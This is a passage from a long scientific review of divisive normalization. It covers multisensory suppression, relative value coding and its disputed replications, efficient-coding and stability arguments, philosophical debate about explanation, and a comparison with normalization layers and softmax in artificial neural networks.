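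One set of parameters roughly matched the cat data, including the finding that two visual stimuli reinforce each other less than a sight and a sound do. To reproduce that finding, the model needs the further assumption that each sense's signal levels off before it reaches the multisensory neuron. Inverse effectiveness itself is weak evidence for a pool, because a neuron whose own output levelled off along the same curve would produce exactly the numbers in the example. An earlier network model had explained inverse effectiveness this way.

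Ohshiro and colleagues therefore looked for a prediction that the rival models did not share. Normalization predicts that a cue that weakly excites a neuron when presented alone will suppress its response to a better cue from the other sense. Carandini and colleagues recorded the same reversal with two gratings in V1. Suppose that a vestibular cue gives a neuron a drive of 40, a visual cue for the wrong heading gives it 5, and each cue adds 40 to the pool. With n = 1 and the same σ and γ, the neuron fires at 67 spikes per second for the vestibular cue, 8 for the visual cue and 45 for both. In simulations, a network with subtractive inhibition produced suppression only when the weaker cue no longer excited the neuron by itself.

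Recordings published by 2011 could not settle the question because it was generally unclear whether the weaker cue had excited the neuron when it appeared alone. *A neural signature of divisive normalization at the level of multisensory integration* (Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis, 2017) reports the effect in many neurons in macaque MSTd but not in MT, where neurons respond to vision but not to balance. Normalization also fitted the MSTd population's responses better than subtractive inhibition did. The comparison with MT suggests that the suppression arises where the senses are combined and is not inherited from earlier visual areas.

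Of the three topics in this section, the merging of senses has the best physiological evidence for division, since a prediction made in advance succeeded where a named rival failed. But a divisor does not have to come from a pool of other neurons. *Conductance-based dendrites perform Bayes-optimal cue integration* describes simulated neurons that produce similar suppression by themselves. Each sense opens channels on its own branch of the cell and pulls the voltage towards a certain level, and the cell settles at an average weighted by conductance:

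V = (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂) / (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)

E₁ and E₂ are the voltages towards which the two senses pull the cell, measured from its resting voltage, g₁ and g₂ are their conductances, and g₀ is the leak conductance. Let E₁ be 20 millivolts, E₂ 10 millivolts and g₀ 10 nanosiemens. If each sense adds 5 nanosiemens, the better cue alone raises the voltage by 6.7 millivolts and both cues together raise it by 7.5. If each adds 40 nanosiemens, the better cue alone raises it by 16 millivolts and both together by 13.3. The second cue therefore excites the cell on its own and increases the response when both cues are weak, but reduces it when both are strong. This is the normalization equation with the cell's own inputs as the pool. Distinguishing it from normalization by a pool of neighbouring neurons would require changing the neighbours' activity while holding the cell's inputs fixed.

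The averaging may also be useful in itself. *Conductance-based dendrites* treats the conductance of each input as a measure of how reliable that cue is. *Multisensory suppressive neurons can implement Bayesian-like nonlinearly weighted sensory combination* proposes that certain neurons compute a weighted average of the cues, as a statistician would with two noisy measurements. The response of these neurons to both cues together lies between their responses to each cue alone. They seem to be more common in the cortex of ferrets and macaques than in the superior colliculus of cats. The proposal explains why the suppression would be useful but doesn't establish what causes it.

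### The value of a reward

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys fire before the animal moves its eyes to a particular part of the visual field, called the neuron's response field. They fire more if the animal expects a larger reward for looking there. In 2011, Kenway Louie, Lauren Grattan and Paul Glimcher asked whether this activity represents the size of the reward itself or its size relative to the other rewards available. They showed monkeys targets worth different amounts of juice, some inside the neuron's response field and some outside it.

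The value of the targets outside the response field mattered. The more they were worth, the less the neuron fired for the target inside, even if that target's own value had not changed. Louie and his co-workers described this with a normalization equation, which in a simple form is

R = γ V_in / (σ + V_in + V_out)

V_in is the value of the target in the response field, and V_out is the total value of the other targets. With γ = 100 and σ = 100 microlitres of juice, a target worth 200 microlitres evokes 67 spikes per second when alone and 40 when another target of the same value appears elsewhere. The second target reduces the response, as a surround does in V1.

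The evidence that LIP represents relative value is stronger than the evidence that a pool of value neurons supplies the divisor. The values in the equation are amounts of juice the experimenters chose, and the recordings measure the responses of single neurons, not the activity of the pool. Attention is also hard to rule out as an explanation. John Maunsell had warned in 2004 that experiments that vary reward usually vary attention as well, and LIP neurons respond to attended places. A valuable target elsewhere may draw attention away from the response field, which would lower the neuron's firing even if the cortex does not divide values.

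Louie and Glimcher cite valuation and decision-making, alongside attention and multisensory integration, as evidence that normalization is canonical. If the value effect in LIP is partly an effect of attention, the evidence from valuation and the evidence from attention are not fully independent.

### Whether a third option changes a choice between two others

If the brain normalizes values, a poor option could affect a choice between two better ones. In the standard theory of rational choice it should not, because the value of an apple compared with an orange does not depend on whether a banana is also available. Dividing two options' values by the same number preserves their ratio, whatever else is available, but the difference between them shrinks as the divisor grows. If the signals then pick up a fixed amount of noise, the chooser will confuse the two options more often.

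For example, suppose two options are worth 10 and 8, with σ = 10 and γ = 100. Without a third option, their signals differ by 7.1 spikes per second. A third option worth 6 reduces the difference to 5.9. If each signal varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second, the better option has the stronger signal 84% of the time without the third option and 80% of the time with it. The effect would disappear if the noise were added before the division, because the divisor would then shrink the noise and the difference by the same factor. Finding no effect on choices therefore would not rule out normalization in LIP neurons.

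Louie, Mel Khaw and Glimcher reported the predicted effect in 2013. People first bid for snack foods to show how much they valued each one, and later chose from sets of three. The more the least valuable item was worth, the less reliably people picked the better of the other two. Monkeys choosing between rewards also showed context effects that the model predicted. Value coding became one of the most ambitious extensions of the normalization model because it used a model of neurons to make a new prediction about behaviour.

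Sebastian Gluth and colleagues failed to find the human effect in 2020. They preregistered two experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. One was a direct replication and the other added eye tracking. The value of the third item did not change how accurately people chose between the other two in either experiment, but people looked at it more when it was more valuable. Gluth and colleagues offered a rival explanation that accounted for the choices, response times and eye movements. In their model, people accumulate evidence for each item over time and attend more to valuable ones.

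Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied in the same journal that divisive normalization does influence such decisions, and Gluth and colleagues then answered them. The exchange produced no result that both sides accept. Such disputes last partly because the expected effect may be small. In the example above, distinguishing 84% from 80% would take roughly a thousand choices in each condition, even if everyone had the same values and the same noise. A preregistered failure to replicate still weighs more than the original finding unless defenders of the effect can say beforehand when it should appear.

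Other experiments had already made the direction of the effect uncertain. In 2014, Bolton Chau and colleagues reported nearly the opposite, that people chose less accurately between two options when a third, unavailable option had a low value. Gluth and two co-workers could not replicate that result either. Chau and colleagues responded in 2020 that a valuable third option improves accuracy in some kinds of choice and reduces it in others. This may be true, but a theory that combines both effects must specify in advance when each applies, or it will fit almost any outcome.

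A 2023 study by Sophie Bavard and Stefano Palminteri tested the form of the normalization directly. They compared division by the summed value of the options with range normalization, which places each option on a scale from the worst available to the best:

(V − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

Earlier experiments could seldom separate the two rules, because the rules often predict the same choices. Their predictions differ when the number of options changes. Under divisive normalization, an option worth 50 shown with one worth 10 has 83% of the total value, and adding a third option worth 30 reduces its share to 56%. Under range normalization, its value is 1 in both cases because it is still the best option. Bavard and Palminteri had people learn the values of options in sets of different sizes and ranges, then tested their preferences between options from different sets. The choices contradicted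 divisive normalization and supported range normalization.

That experiment tested values that people learn from feedback, and the brain might treat the known value of a snack differently. It also doesn't contradict the LIP recordings. But range normalization also makes values relative and involves division, though its denominator isn't a constant plus the summed activity of a pool. The fact that choices depend on context is therefore not enough to show that the equation from V1 applies to them.

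## Theoretical arguments for why division would recur

No single mechanism accounts for division in both flies and cats, so division may recur because it is useful. Theorists have proposed many benefits, but almost any operation has some. A convincing argument should also show that dividing by the pooled activity of a group of neurons works better than simpler operations, such as subtraction or a limit on each neuron's own output, and that the benefit matters in the systems where physiologists have found division.

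### Why filter outputs grow and shrink together

The most developed argument comes from efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory systems are adapted to the statistics of natural signals so that a limited number of neurons and spikes carries as much information as possible. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that they do this by reducing redundancy, so that each neuron repeats as little as possible of what the others already signal.

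Linear filters with the right receptive fields produce uncorrelated outputs. But in *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization*, Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) found that the responses of oriented filters to natural images still depend strongly on one another, even when the filters are chosen to make their responses as independent as possible.

The filters' outputs vary together in magnitude. A patch of clear sky leaves nearly every filter's output close to zero, while a patch of foliage gives many filters large outputs, some positive and some negative. A large output from one filter therefore makes a large output from its neighbour more likely, but it is little help in predicting whether that output will be positive or negative.

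Wainwright and Simoncelli had described this pattern with a model called a Gaussian scale mixture:

x_i = z u_i

Here x_i is the output of filter i, and the u_i are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The positive number z is the same for all filters in a neighbourhood but varies from patch to patch.

Suppose half of all patches are smooth, with z = 1, and half are textured, with z = 10. If one filter's output is 10, the patch is almost certainly textured, and a neighbour's output has a standard deviation of 10. If the first output is 0.5, the patch is probably smooth, and the neighbour's standard deviation is about 3.3. Yet the two outputs, x₁ and x₂, are uncorrelated, because the average of x₁x₂ is the average of z² times the average of u₁u₂, and the average of u₁u₂ is zero.

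More linear filtering would not remove z, because any weighted sum of the outputs is z times a weighted sum of the u_i. The system has to divide to remove it.

The neighbours' outputs give an estimate of z. The average of their squares is z² times the average of u_k², which is close to 1 when there are many neighbours. This estimate of z² is typically off by 50% with eight neighbours and 10% with 200. Dividing x_j by the square root of the estimate leaves approximately u_j, which is independent of the other filters.

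With few neighbours, it helps to combine their outputs with prior information about which values of z² are common. If z² follows an inverse gamma distribution, a standard choice in statistics for an unknown variance, its expected value given the neighbours is exactly

σ² + w Σ_k x_k²

where σ² and w are constants that depend on the distribution and on the number of neighbours. Dividing x_j² by this expression gives the normalization equation with n = 2. In this derivation, σ represents what is known about the scale before the neighbours respond.

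### What the image statistics predict

Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, applied the idea to both images and sounds. They rectified the output of each filter and divided it by a weighted sum of its neighbours' rectified outputs. They chose the weights to suit a general collection of natural signals instead of fitting them to neural data. The model filters reproduced some of the nonlinear behaviour of V1 cells for images and of auditory nerve fibres for sounds.

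This supports the model better than an ordinary fit would, because the constants came from the environment. The support is still limited because the phenomena were already familiar, and in a doctoral thesis on the same work, Schwartz claims only that the model accounts for some nonlinear properties of "typical" neurons.

The theory also implies that a neighbour should have a large weight in the pool if its output is a good predictor of the strength of the filter's own output. In photographs, contours and textures continue from place to place, so the best predictors are usually filters with similar orientations at nearby positions. The pool should therefore be tuned to favour these filters. Twenty years later, Burg and colleagues found such tuning in the weights they learned from macaque V1 data.

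The pool should also change with the image. If the surround belongs to a different object from the centre, it has its own z, and dividing by that z would add an unrelated variable to the response. This could explain why Coen-Cagli, Kohn and Schwartz found in 2015 that normalization in single neurons depended on statistical relationships within the image. The theory explains masking by gratings less well, because this masking hardly depends on the mask's orientation. If the suppression begins with saturation in the thalamus, it may be a by-product of earlier processing rather than a result of efficient coding in V1.

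### How much division removes

Dividing by an estimate of z removes the shared scale completely only if the estimate is perfect and σ is negligible. Fabian Sinz and Matthias Bethge concluded in 2013 that, in the realistic case, division with a fixed σ is rather inefficient at removing the dependence between filters.

Suppose, for example, that x = zu, with u = 0.8 and σ = 1, and that the pool measures z² perfectly. The response is then x² / (1 + z²), which is 0.32 in a smooth patch (z = 1) and 0.63 in a textured one (z = 10). Without division, the squared outputs would be 0.64 and 64. Division reduces a hundredfold difference to about a twofold one, but the remaining difference affects every neuron in the neighbourhood at once, so their responses still depend on one another.

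A very small σ causes a different problem. If σ is zero and each neuron is included in its own normalization pool, the squared responses always sum to the same total, so in a pool of two neurons either response determines the size of the other. This dependence weakens in large pools.

Sinz and Bethge addressed this by letting σ follow recent contrast, as it does when real neurons adapt. If σ rises to 10 in the textured patch, the response there is also 0.32, so the difference disappears. They found that this adaptation made division much more efficient. On this account, the efficiency benefit proposed to explain division depends on changes over time that the basic equation leaves out.

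The benefit of division also depends on how it is measured. Iyer and Burge measured how sensitive a model neuron was to differences between two randomly chosen natural images, by dividing the difference between its average responses to them by its internal noise. After division by the contrast in each neuron's preferred feature, the responses to natural images were Gaussian, as the scale mixture predicts once z is divided out. The average sensitivity is the ratio of the spread of responses across images to the internal noise, multiplied by 1.13 for a Gaussian distribution or 1.06 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

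The highest possible factor for any distribution with the same spread is about 1.15. The bell curve is therefore nearly optimal, but it improves on the Laplace distribution by only 6%. For telling images apart with a single neuron, the spread of the responses matters much more than the shape that division gives their distribution.

### When division is the best possible code

Bucher and Brandenburger (2022) proved that, when noise is low, divisive normalization is an efficient code if and only if its inputs follow a multivariate Pareto distribution, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

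A single neuron with the response R = γx / (σ + x) illustrates this. When there is little noise, the neuron carries the most information about its input if it uses every response level equally often, which engineers call histogram equalization. This requires the inputs to follow a Pareto distribution in which the share below any value x is x / (σ + x). A quarter of the inputs then lie below σ/3, half below σ and three quarters below 3σ.

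With N neurons, an exponent of 1 and a pool that includes all of them, the corresponding density is

p(x₁, …, x_N) ∝ 1 / (σ + Σ_k x_k)^(N+1)

Division spreads inputs with this density evenly over all combinations of responses that add up to less than γ. These inputs also have the form z u_i, but the u_i are positive and follow an exponential distribution instead of a bell curve. If one input is x₁, each of the others averages σ + x₁, so strong inputs tend to occur together, as strong filter responses to natural images do.

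The theorem makes the efficiency argument easier to test. In the simplest case above, σ should equal the median input, so neurons that receive inputs twice as strong should have twice the semi-saturation constant. Bucher and Brandenburger point out that such predictions apply to any sense whose input distribution researchers can measure. They also extended the theorem to responses with a metabolic cost, where different costs correspond to different input distributions. So a mismatch between σ and the median input would count against one assumption about metabolic cost, but not necessarily against efficient coding.

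The theorem's "only if" also means that division is not the best code for other inputs. Real inputs can follow a Pareto distribution only up to a maximum, since a grating's contrast cannot exceed 100%. The calculation also assumes a ceiling on the population's total response without explaining why there should be one. Under that ceiling, the most informative responses are not quite independent, because a high response from one neuron leaves less room for the others. The correlation between each pair is −0.33 with three neurons but only −0.01 with 100. Barlow's principle and the Pareto theorem therefore lead to slightly different codes for small populations and almost the same code for large ones.

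### Range, invariance and easier decoding

Carandini and Heeger listed several further benefits, including better use of a neuron's limited range of firing rates. Any saturating curve compresses a wide range of inputs, but a divisor that follows the surrounding activity also shifts the steep part of the curve to the current inputs. Light adaptation is a clear example, and it shows that a cell can get this benefit from its own recent inputs, without a pool of other neurons.

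Invariance to stimulus intensity is a stronger reason for neurons to share a divisor. A shared divisor preserves the ratios between responses, so the pattern of activity can identify an odour at many concentrations or an orientation at many contrasts. Separate saturation in each neuron would distort those ratios. But a fly following a smell to its source needs to know the concentration, so discarding intensity helps only if the animal doesn't need it or another signal carries it.

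Normalization also makes responses easier for later neurons to decode. Suppose three MT neurons prefer speeds of 10, 20 and 30 degrees per second and fire at 20, 60 and 20 spikes per second. Multiplying each preferred speed by its neuron's firing rate, adding the products and dividing by 100, the total firing rate, gives the correct speed, 20. If lower contrast halved all three rates, the same calculation, still dividing by 100, would give 10. A later neuron with fixed connections can therefore estimate speed correctly only if the total firing rate stays constant.

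A fixed threshold can separate two odours only if a strong dose of one does not resemble a weak dose of the other. Without early division, a later stage would have to divide instead, so this argument explains why dividing early is convenient but not why the brain needs to divide at all.

These benefits are compatible, and Carandini and Heeger suggest that different ones may matter in different systems. This is plausible but weakens the explanation. If the olfactory system uses division for invariance, the retina for dynamic range and V1 for reducing redundancy, then the same equation recurs for several reasons, and each needs its own evidence.

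### Sparse and predictive coding

Two other influential theories of the visual cortex are also based on efficient coding. In sparse coding, a population of neurons represents an image patch as a sum of learned features, with most of the neurons nearly silent. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that features learned this way from natural images resemble the receptive fields of V1 simple cells. In predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied to the visual cortex in 1999, a higher layer sends a prediction of the input down to a lower layer, and the lower layer sends back only the error.

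Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, show that in a network with two layers the two theories can lead to identical equations. This requires the feedback to be linear and the learning rule to keep the weights at a fixed length. The responses s then change according to

ds/dt ∝ Aᵀ(x − As) − H(s)

Here x is the input, the columns of A are the learned features, and As is the network's prediction of the input. The term Aᵀ(x − As) measures how well each feature matches the difference between the input and the prediction. H reduces each neuron's response by an amount that depends only on that response. Lian and Burkitt compare H to homeostasis, the processes by which real neurons keep their activity within bounds.

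For a single neuron with a weight of 1, the response settles where x − s = H(s). To make it follow the normalization curve s = γx^n / (σ^n + x^n), Lian and Burkitt solve that curve for x and subtract s:

H(s) = σ (γ/s − 1)^(−1/n) − s, for s < γ

The table gives values for one of their examples, with γ = 3, σ = 2 and n = 2.

| Input x | Response s | H(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
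| 10 | 2.88 | 7.12 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 97.00 |

H stays small for weak responses and grows without limit as the response approaches 3. This choice of H makes the two models exactly equivalent for one neuron. The same steps would turn any smoothly rising curve into a sparse coding model, so the result shows that sparse coding is compatible with normalization but not that sparse coding leads to normalization. A single neuron also has no pool apart from itself. For a network, Lian and Burkitt describe how each normalized response grows with input strength, but they have no formula for the H that would reproduce the whole model.

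They simulated this case by training a network on patches of ten natural images, using a similar H that rose gently at first and then steeply. The 37 model neurons they analysed had receptive fields like those of simple cells. The neurons' responses saturated with contrast, both for preferred gratings and for gratings tilted by 30°. Removing H after training eliminated the saturation in the example neuron. An earlier sparse coding model had reproduced several other nonlinear properties of V1 cells but not contrast saturation.

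The network's saturation is weaker evidence for a link to normalization. H depends only on the neuron's own response, so it is closer to a compressive nonlinearity than to division by a pool, and the recordings with tilted gratings count against a compressive nonlinearity. Neurons in the network affect one another by subtraction, through the prediction As, but Lian and Burkitt note that this effect is usually weak after learning because the features overlap little. Masking would be a better test of the link than saturation.

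### Stability

Division may also keep a circuit from running out of control. Cortical neurons excite one another, and mutual excitation can feed on itself. Suppose that a neuron with drive D excites itself with strength w, so that its activity follows

τ dy/dt = −y + D + w y

With input D and recurrent excitation of strength w, activity settles at D / (1 − w) if w is less than 1 and grows without limit if w is greater than 1. In a network, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connection strengths takes the place of w, so slightly strengthening many connections can push a stable network past this threshold.

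In 2019, Heeger and Wayne Mackey introduced a family of circuits called ORGaNICs (oscillatory recurrent gated neural integrator circuits), in which inhibitory cells control the strength of the recurrent excitation. The simplest has one excitatory cell, with activity y, and one inhibitory cell, with activity a:

τ_y dy/dt = −y + D + (1 − √a) y

τ_a da/dt = −a + σ² + a y²

When both activities stop changing, y√a = D and a = σ² + D². The excitatory cell's firing rate is y², which equals D² / (σ² + D²), the normalization equation for a pool of one cell.

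Near this point, a two-by-two matrix describes how each rate of change depends on each activity. If the matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant, the circuit returns to the point after a small disturbance. The trace is −√a/τ_y − σ²/(a τ_a), and the determinant is √a/(τ_y τ_a). Since a, σ and the time constants are positive, both conditions always hold, without fine-tuning. Shivang Rawat, Heeger and Stefano Martiniani proved in 2024 that stability holds for any number of neurons, as long as each excitatory neuron excites only itself, with a strength of 1.

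Real cortical neurons also excite their neighbours. In the preprint *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization*, Morone, Rawat and colleagues (2025) added random connections with an average strength of zero to the self-excitation. These connections would immediately destabilize a linear network, because the self-excitation is already at the limit of stability. The normalizing circuit remained stable over a wide range of connection strengths, and its responses still followed the normalization equation on average.

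The range depends on the input. Morone and colleagues treat normalization as lost when a neuron's response varies across random networks by as much as its average response. With σ = 0.1, their approximate formula implies that this happens when the largest eigenvalue reaches about 1.2 for very weak input and about 3.1 for an input of 0.5. The network also begins to take much longer to settle at that point. Stronger connections eventually cause lasting oscillations and then instability.

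This argument applies only to circuits with strong recurrent excitation. It cannot explain division in photoreceptors or in the fly's antennal lobe, whose known mechanisms do not rely on such excitation. Stability also does not require division. In the stabilized supralinear network, inhibition restrains excitation without following the normalization equation exactly. Heeger and Mackey designed their circuit to normalize, so the proofs show only that a network can divide and remain stable.

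*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2026) directly compares divisive and subtractive inhibition in trained artificial networks. It reports that subtraction could hold a fixed memory, but only division kept the memory intact while inputs were changing it.

### Does an equation explain anything?

Carandini and Heeger concluded that the computation recurs, but not the mechanism. Philosophers of science disagree about whether describing a computation without its mechanism can explain how neurons behave.

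Mechanist philosophers hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts that produce it, what the parts do and how they fit together. In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned this into a test for mathematical models. Under their test, a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of the real mechanism, and its equations to causal relations between them. A model without this correspondence may describe and predict the phenomenon very well, but it does not explain it.

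By this test, the equation explains responses in the fly's antennal lobe, where most of its terms stand for something an experimenter can measure or change. It only describes responses in V1, where nobody has identified a set of cells whose summed activity is the denominator, and masking may not involve such a set.

Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that the mechanists' test is too narrow, using normalization as one of her main examples. Neuroscientists may want to know why neurons respond as they do, as well as how. The reason may be that the response encodes the neurons' inputs efficiently. Adding details about synapses or membranes would not improve this explanation, because the code would be equally efficient in any material. Chirimuuta therefore regards efficient coding explanations as a distinct kind, to be judged by their own standards.

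Mechanists reply that applying to many cases does not make an equation explanatory. If neural circuits in flies and cats divide by different means, there are two mechanisms to explain, and an equation that covers both leaves out how each one works. Kaplan has defended the mechanists' view along these lines. On this view, "canonical computation" is a useful label for a pattern, and circuit experiments provide the explanations.

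Critics also doubt that the mathematics of normalization explains much by itself. A standard example of a mathematical explanation, from the philosopher Alan Baker, concerns North American cicadas, which emerge every 13 or 17 years. Populations with cycles of 12 and 16 years would meet every 48 years, but cycles of 13 and 17 years coincide only every 221 years because the two numbers have no common factor. If meeting is harmful, number theory explains why cycles like these are an advantage. Nothing comparable determines the normalization exponent in V1, which varies from cell to cell and is chosen by researchers to fit the data. When Chirimuuta defended distinctively mathematical explanations in 2017, she used the shape of V1 receptive fields as her case, not normalization.

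The Pareto theorem partly answers this criticism, since it derives the form of the division from the distribution of the inputs. It also shows that an efficiency explanation can lead to predictions of its own. Researchers can use the theorem to predict what should happen to σ if the contrasts in an animal's surroundings doubled, which they could not do from a wiring diagram alone. They would still need a wiring diagram to predict the effect of a drug like gabazine.

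Efficiency is therefore a reasonable explanation for why division recurs across different mechanisms, but it is well developed only for early vision and, to a lesser degree, hearing. Extending it to other systems requires measuring their inputs to test whether division suits them. The explanation also requires evidence that evolution, development or learning favoured division because it is efficient, since a useful property can arise as a side effect of something else.

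### The canonical microcircuit

The cortex looks similar almost everywhere, with about six layers and the same main types of cell, yet different areas handle vision, hearing, movement and planning. An older explanation is that the cortex has a canonical wiring diagram, so all areas may run the same basic circuit on different inputs. David Marr proposed a theory of this kind in 1970, and Gordon Shepherd proposed a basic cortical circuit based on his work on smell.

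Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge introduced the term "canonical microcircuit" in 1989. They recorded from cells in cat V1 while stimulating the pathway from the thalamus with brief electrical pulses, and reproduced the responses with a model of three interconnected groups of neurons, two excitatory (one in the upper layers and one in the deeper layers) and one inhibitory. Thalamic fibres make up only a small share of the synapses in V1, about 5% by one estimate. So in this model the excitatory cells amplify the thalamic signal by exciting one another, and small changes in inhibition can greatly change how much they amplify it.

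The microcircuit could carry out something like normalization by amplifying strong inputs less than weak ones, as the stabilized supralinear network does. But the microcircuit claim and the normalization claim could each be true without the other. Evidence for the microcircuit comes from anatomy and applies only to the cortex, so normalization in a fly, which has no cortex, is irrelevant to it. Finding very different wiring in two cortical areas would weaken the microcircuit claim but not the claim that both areas perform division.

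A circuit that recurs throughout the cortex might also matter less than its recurrence suggests. Stefan Haeusler and Wolfgang Maass tested this by simulating a network of about 500 neurons whose connections matched measurements from the layers of the cortex. It did better at simple tasks, such as telling two sequences of spikes apart, than a network with completely scrambled connections. But it did hardly any better than one in which they scrambled the connections but kept the number each neuron had. Most of its advantage therefore came from how the number of connections varied across neurons, not from the particular pattern of connections between layers.

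Canonical computations have the opposite weakness, which is that a sufficiently general equation can recur almost by definition. In 2008, Minjoon Kouh and Tomaso Poggio proposed

y = Σ_i w_i x_i^p / (k + (Σ_i x_i^q)^r)

as a canonical operation of the cortex. Different exponents turn it into divisive normalization, the energy model of complex cells, a bell-shaped tuning curve or an operation that picks out the largest input. For example, let the weights and r be 1, and k be 0. With inputs of 1 and 2, setting p = 3 and q = 2 gives 1.8, while p = 11 and q = 10 gives 1.999, almost exactly the larger input. One formula for so many operations is convenient, but finding that an area fits it says little until the exponents are known.

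In the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing. The animals' auditory cortex developed neurons tuned to orientation, arranged in a map resembling the one in V1. This supports the idea that cortical areas begin with much in common, but it also means a neuron's function depends heavily on the signals it receives while it develops, so neither a fixed circuit nor a fixed equation explains how a piece of cortex comes to do its particular job.

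Most accounts of normalization start from the adult circuit. Lian and Burkitt built a model that learns its receptive fields from images, but they chose by hand the function that makes its responses saturate.

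## Normalization in artificial neural networks

Most artificial neural networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the activity of the artificial neurons. Engineers added these layers mainly to make training faster and more stable. Most of them divide by some measure of activity, but they differ from the neural equation in ways that determine whether a network can show contrast saturation or masking.

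### Five formulas

In each formula, x_j is the value of unit j before normalization and y_j is its value after, so they correspond to the drive and the response.

Local response normalization is the closest to the neural equation. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used it in AlexNet, the convolutional network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012:

y_j = x_j / (2 + 0.0001 Σ_i x_i²)^0.75

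The sum runs over five neighbouring features at the same position in the image. The inputs are already rectified, so they cannot be negative. The constant 2 dominates until the sum of squares reaches 20,000, much as σ does in V1. Because the divisor eventually grows faster than the numerator, the output of a single active feature peaks at an input of 200 and then falls, as in a V1 cell that supersaturates.

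Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015:

y_j = g_j (x_j − μ_j) / √(v_j + ε) + b_j

Here μ_j and v_j are the mean and variance of unit j's input over a batch, a group of examples that the network processes together during training. The network learns g_j and b_j, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, engineers fix μ_j and v_j at their averages over the training data. The layer then only multiplies each unit's input by one fixed number and adds another, so it cannot produce saturation or masking.

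Layer normalization, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2016, uses the same formula but takes the mean μ and variance v over all the units in a layer for a single example. RMS normalization, where RMS stands for root mean square, leaves out the subtraction:

y_j = g_j x_j / √(ε + (1/N) Σ_i x_i²)

Layer and RMS normalization are standard in transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a long list of numbers. Each list has its own divisor, so one token's activity does not directly suppress another's in the way that a stimulus in the surround suppresses a neuron's response in V1.

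Transformers also use the softmax function:

y_j = e^(x_j) / Σ_i e^(x_i)

Softmax turns a language model's final scores into probabilities for the next token. It also sets the weights in the attention layers, where each token gathers information from others.

| Operation | What forms the divisor | One input or many | Subtracts a mean | Role of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural equation | Activity of many neurons | One, sometimes with the recent past | No | Sets where responses level off |
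| Local response normalization | Five neighbouring features at one position | One | No | Sets where responses level off |
| Batch normalization | One unit's values across a batch | Many | Yes | Prevents division by zero |
| Layer normalization | All units in the layer | One | Yes | Prevents division by zero |
| RMS normalization | All units in the layer | One | No | Prevents division by zero |
| Softmax | Exponentials of all competing scores | One | No | No constant |

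### One vector through four formulas

RMS normalization is closer to the neural equation than it looks. With g_j = 1, squaring its output and dividing by N gives

x_j² / (Nε + Σ_i x_i²)

This is the neural equation with n = 2, γ = 1 and σ² = Nε. The main differences are that x_j can be negative and that σ is far smaller relative to the inputs. With a typical ε of 0.00001, ε matters only when the units' inputs are around 0.003 or less. An RMS layer therefore almost always works in the saturated regime, whereas a V1 neuron moves from the unsaturated regime into the saturated one as contrast rises.

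The table uses the drives 10, 20 and 40 from earlier. The neural equation has n = 2, σ = 10 and γ = 100, and the learned parameters in the artificial layers are set to have no effect. The softmax inputs are divided by 10 because otherwise the output for the largest would be almost 1 and the others almost 0.

| Inputs | Layer normalization | RMS normalization | Neural equation | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
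| 10, 20, 40 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 | 0.38, 0.76, 1.51 | 4.5, 18.2, 72.7 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 |
| 20, 40, 80 (doubled) | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 | 0.38, 0.76, 1.51 | 4.7, 18.8, 75.3 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 (a hundredth) | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 | 0.38, 0.76, 1.51 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 |
| 20, 30, 50 (10 added to each) | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 | 0.56, 0.84, 1.40 | 10.3, 23.1, 64.1 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 |
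| 10, 20, 120 (largest tripled) | −0.81, −0.60, 1.41 | 0.14, 0.28, 1.70 | 0.7, 2.7, 96.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

Layer and RMS normalization give the same output when an input is made a hundred times weaker, whereas the neural equation gives almost no response to the weaker input because of the constant σ in its denominator. Without σ, a visual system would amplify the noise from a blank screen until it was as strong as the response to a bright scene.

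The last row is a masking test, since only the third input changes. RMS normalization and the neural equation reduce both of the other outputs. Layer normalization lowers the second but raises the first from −1.07 to −0.81, because the standard deviation grows more than the first input's distance from the mean. With layer normalization, a unit's output can therefore increase when a competitor's input grows, which cannot happen under the neural equation.

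Softmax responds to differences between its inputs, whereas the neural equation responds mainly to their ratios. Adding 10 to every input leaves softmax's output unchanged, and doubling every input sharpens it. But if we count the exponentials as the drives, softmax is exactly the neural equation with n = 1, γ = 1 and σ = 0. Some transformers, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, also have a counterpart of σ, a learned term in the softmax denominator of each attention head that lets the head give little weight to every token. Conversely, Varma (2026), in *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition*, proposes that the brain could choose between categories such as words by divisive normalization, but the model is speculative and no recordings support it.

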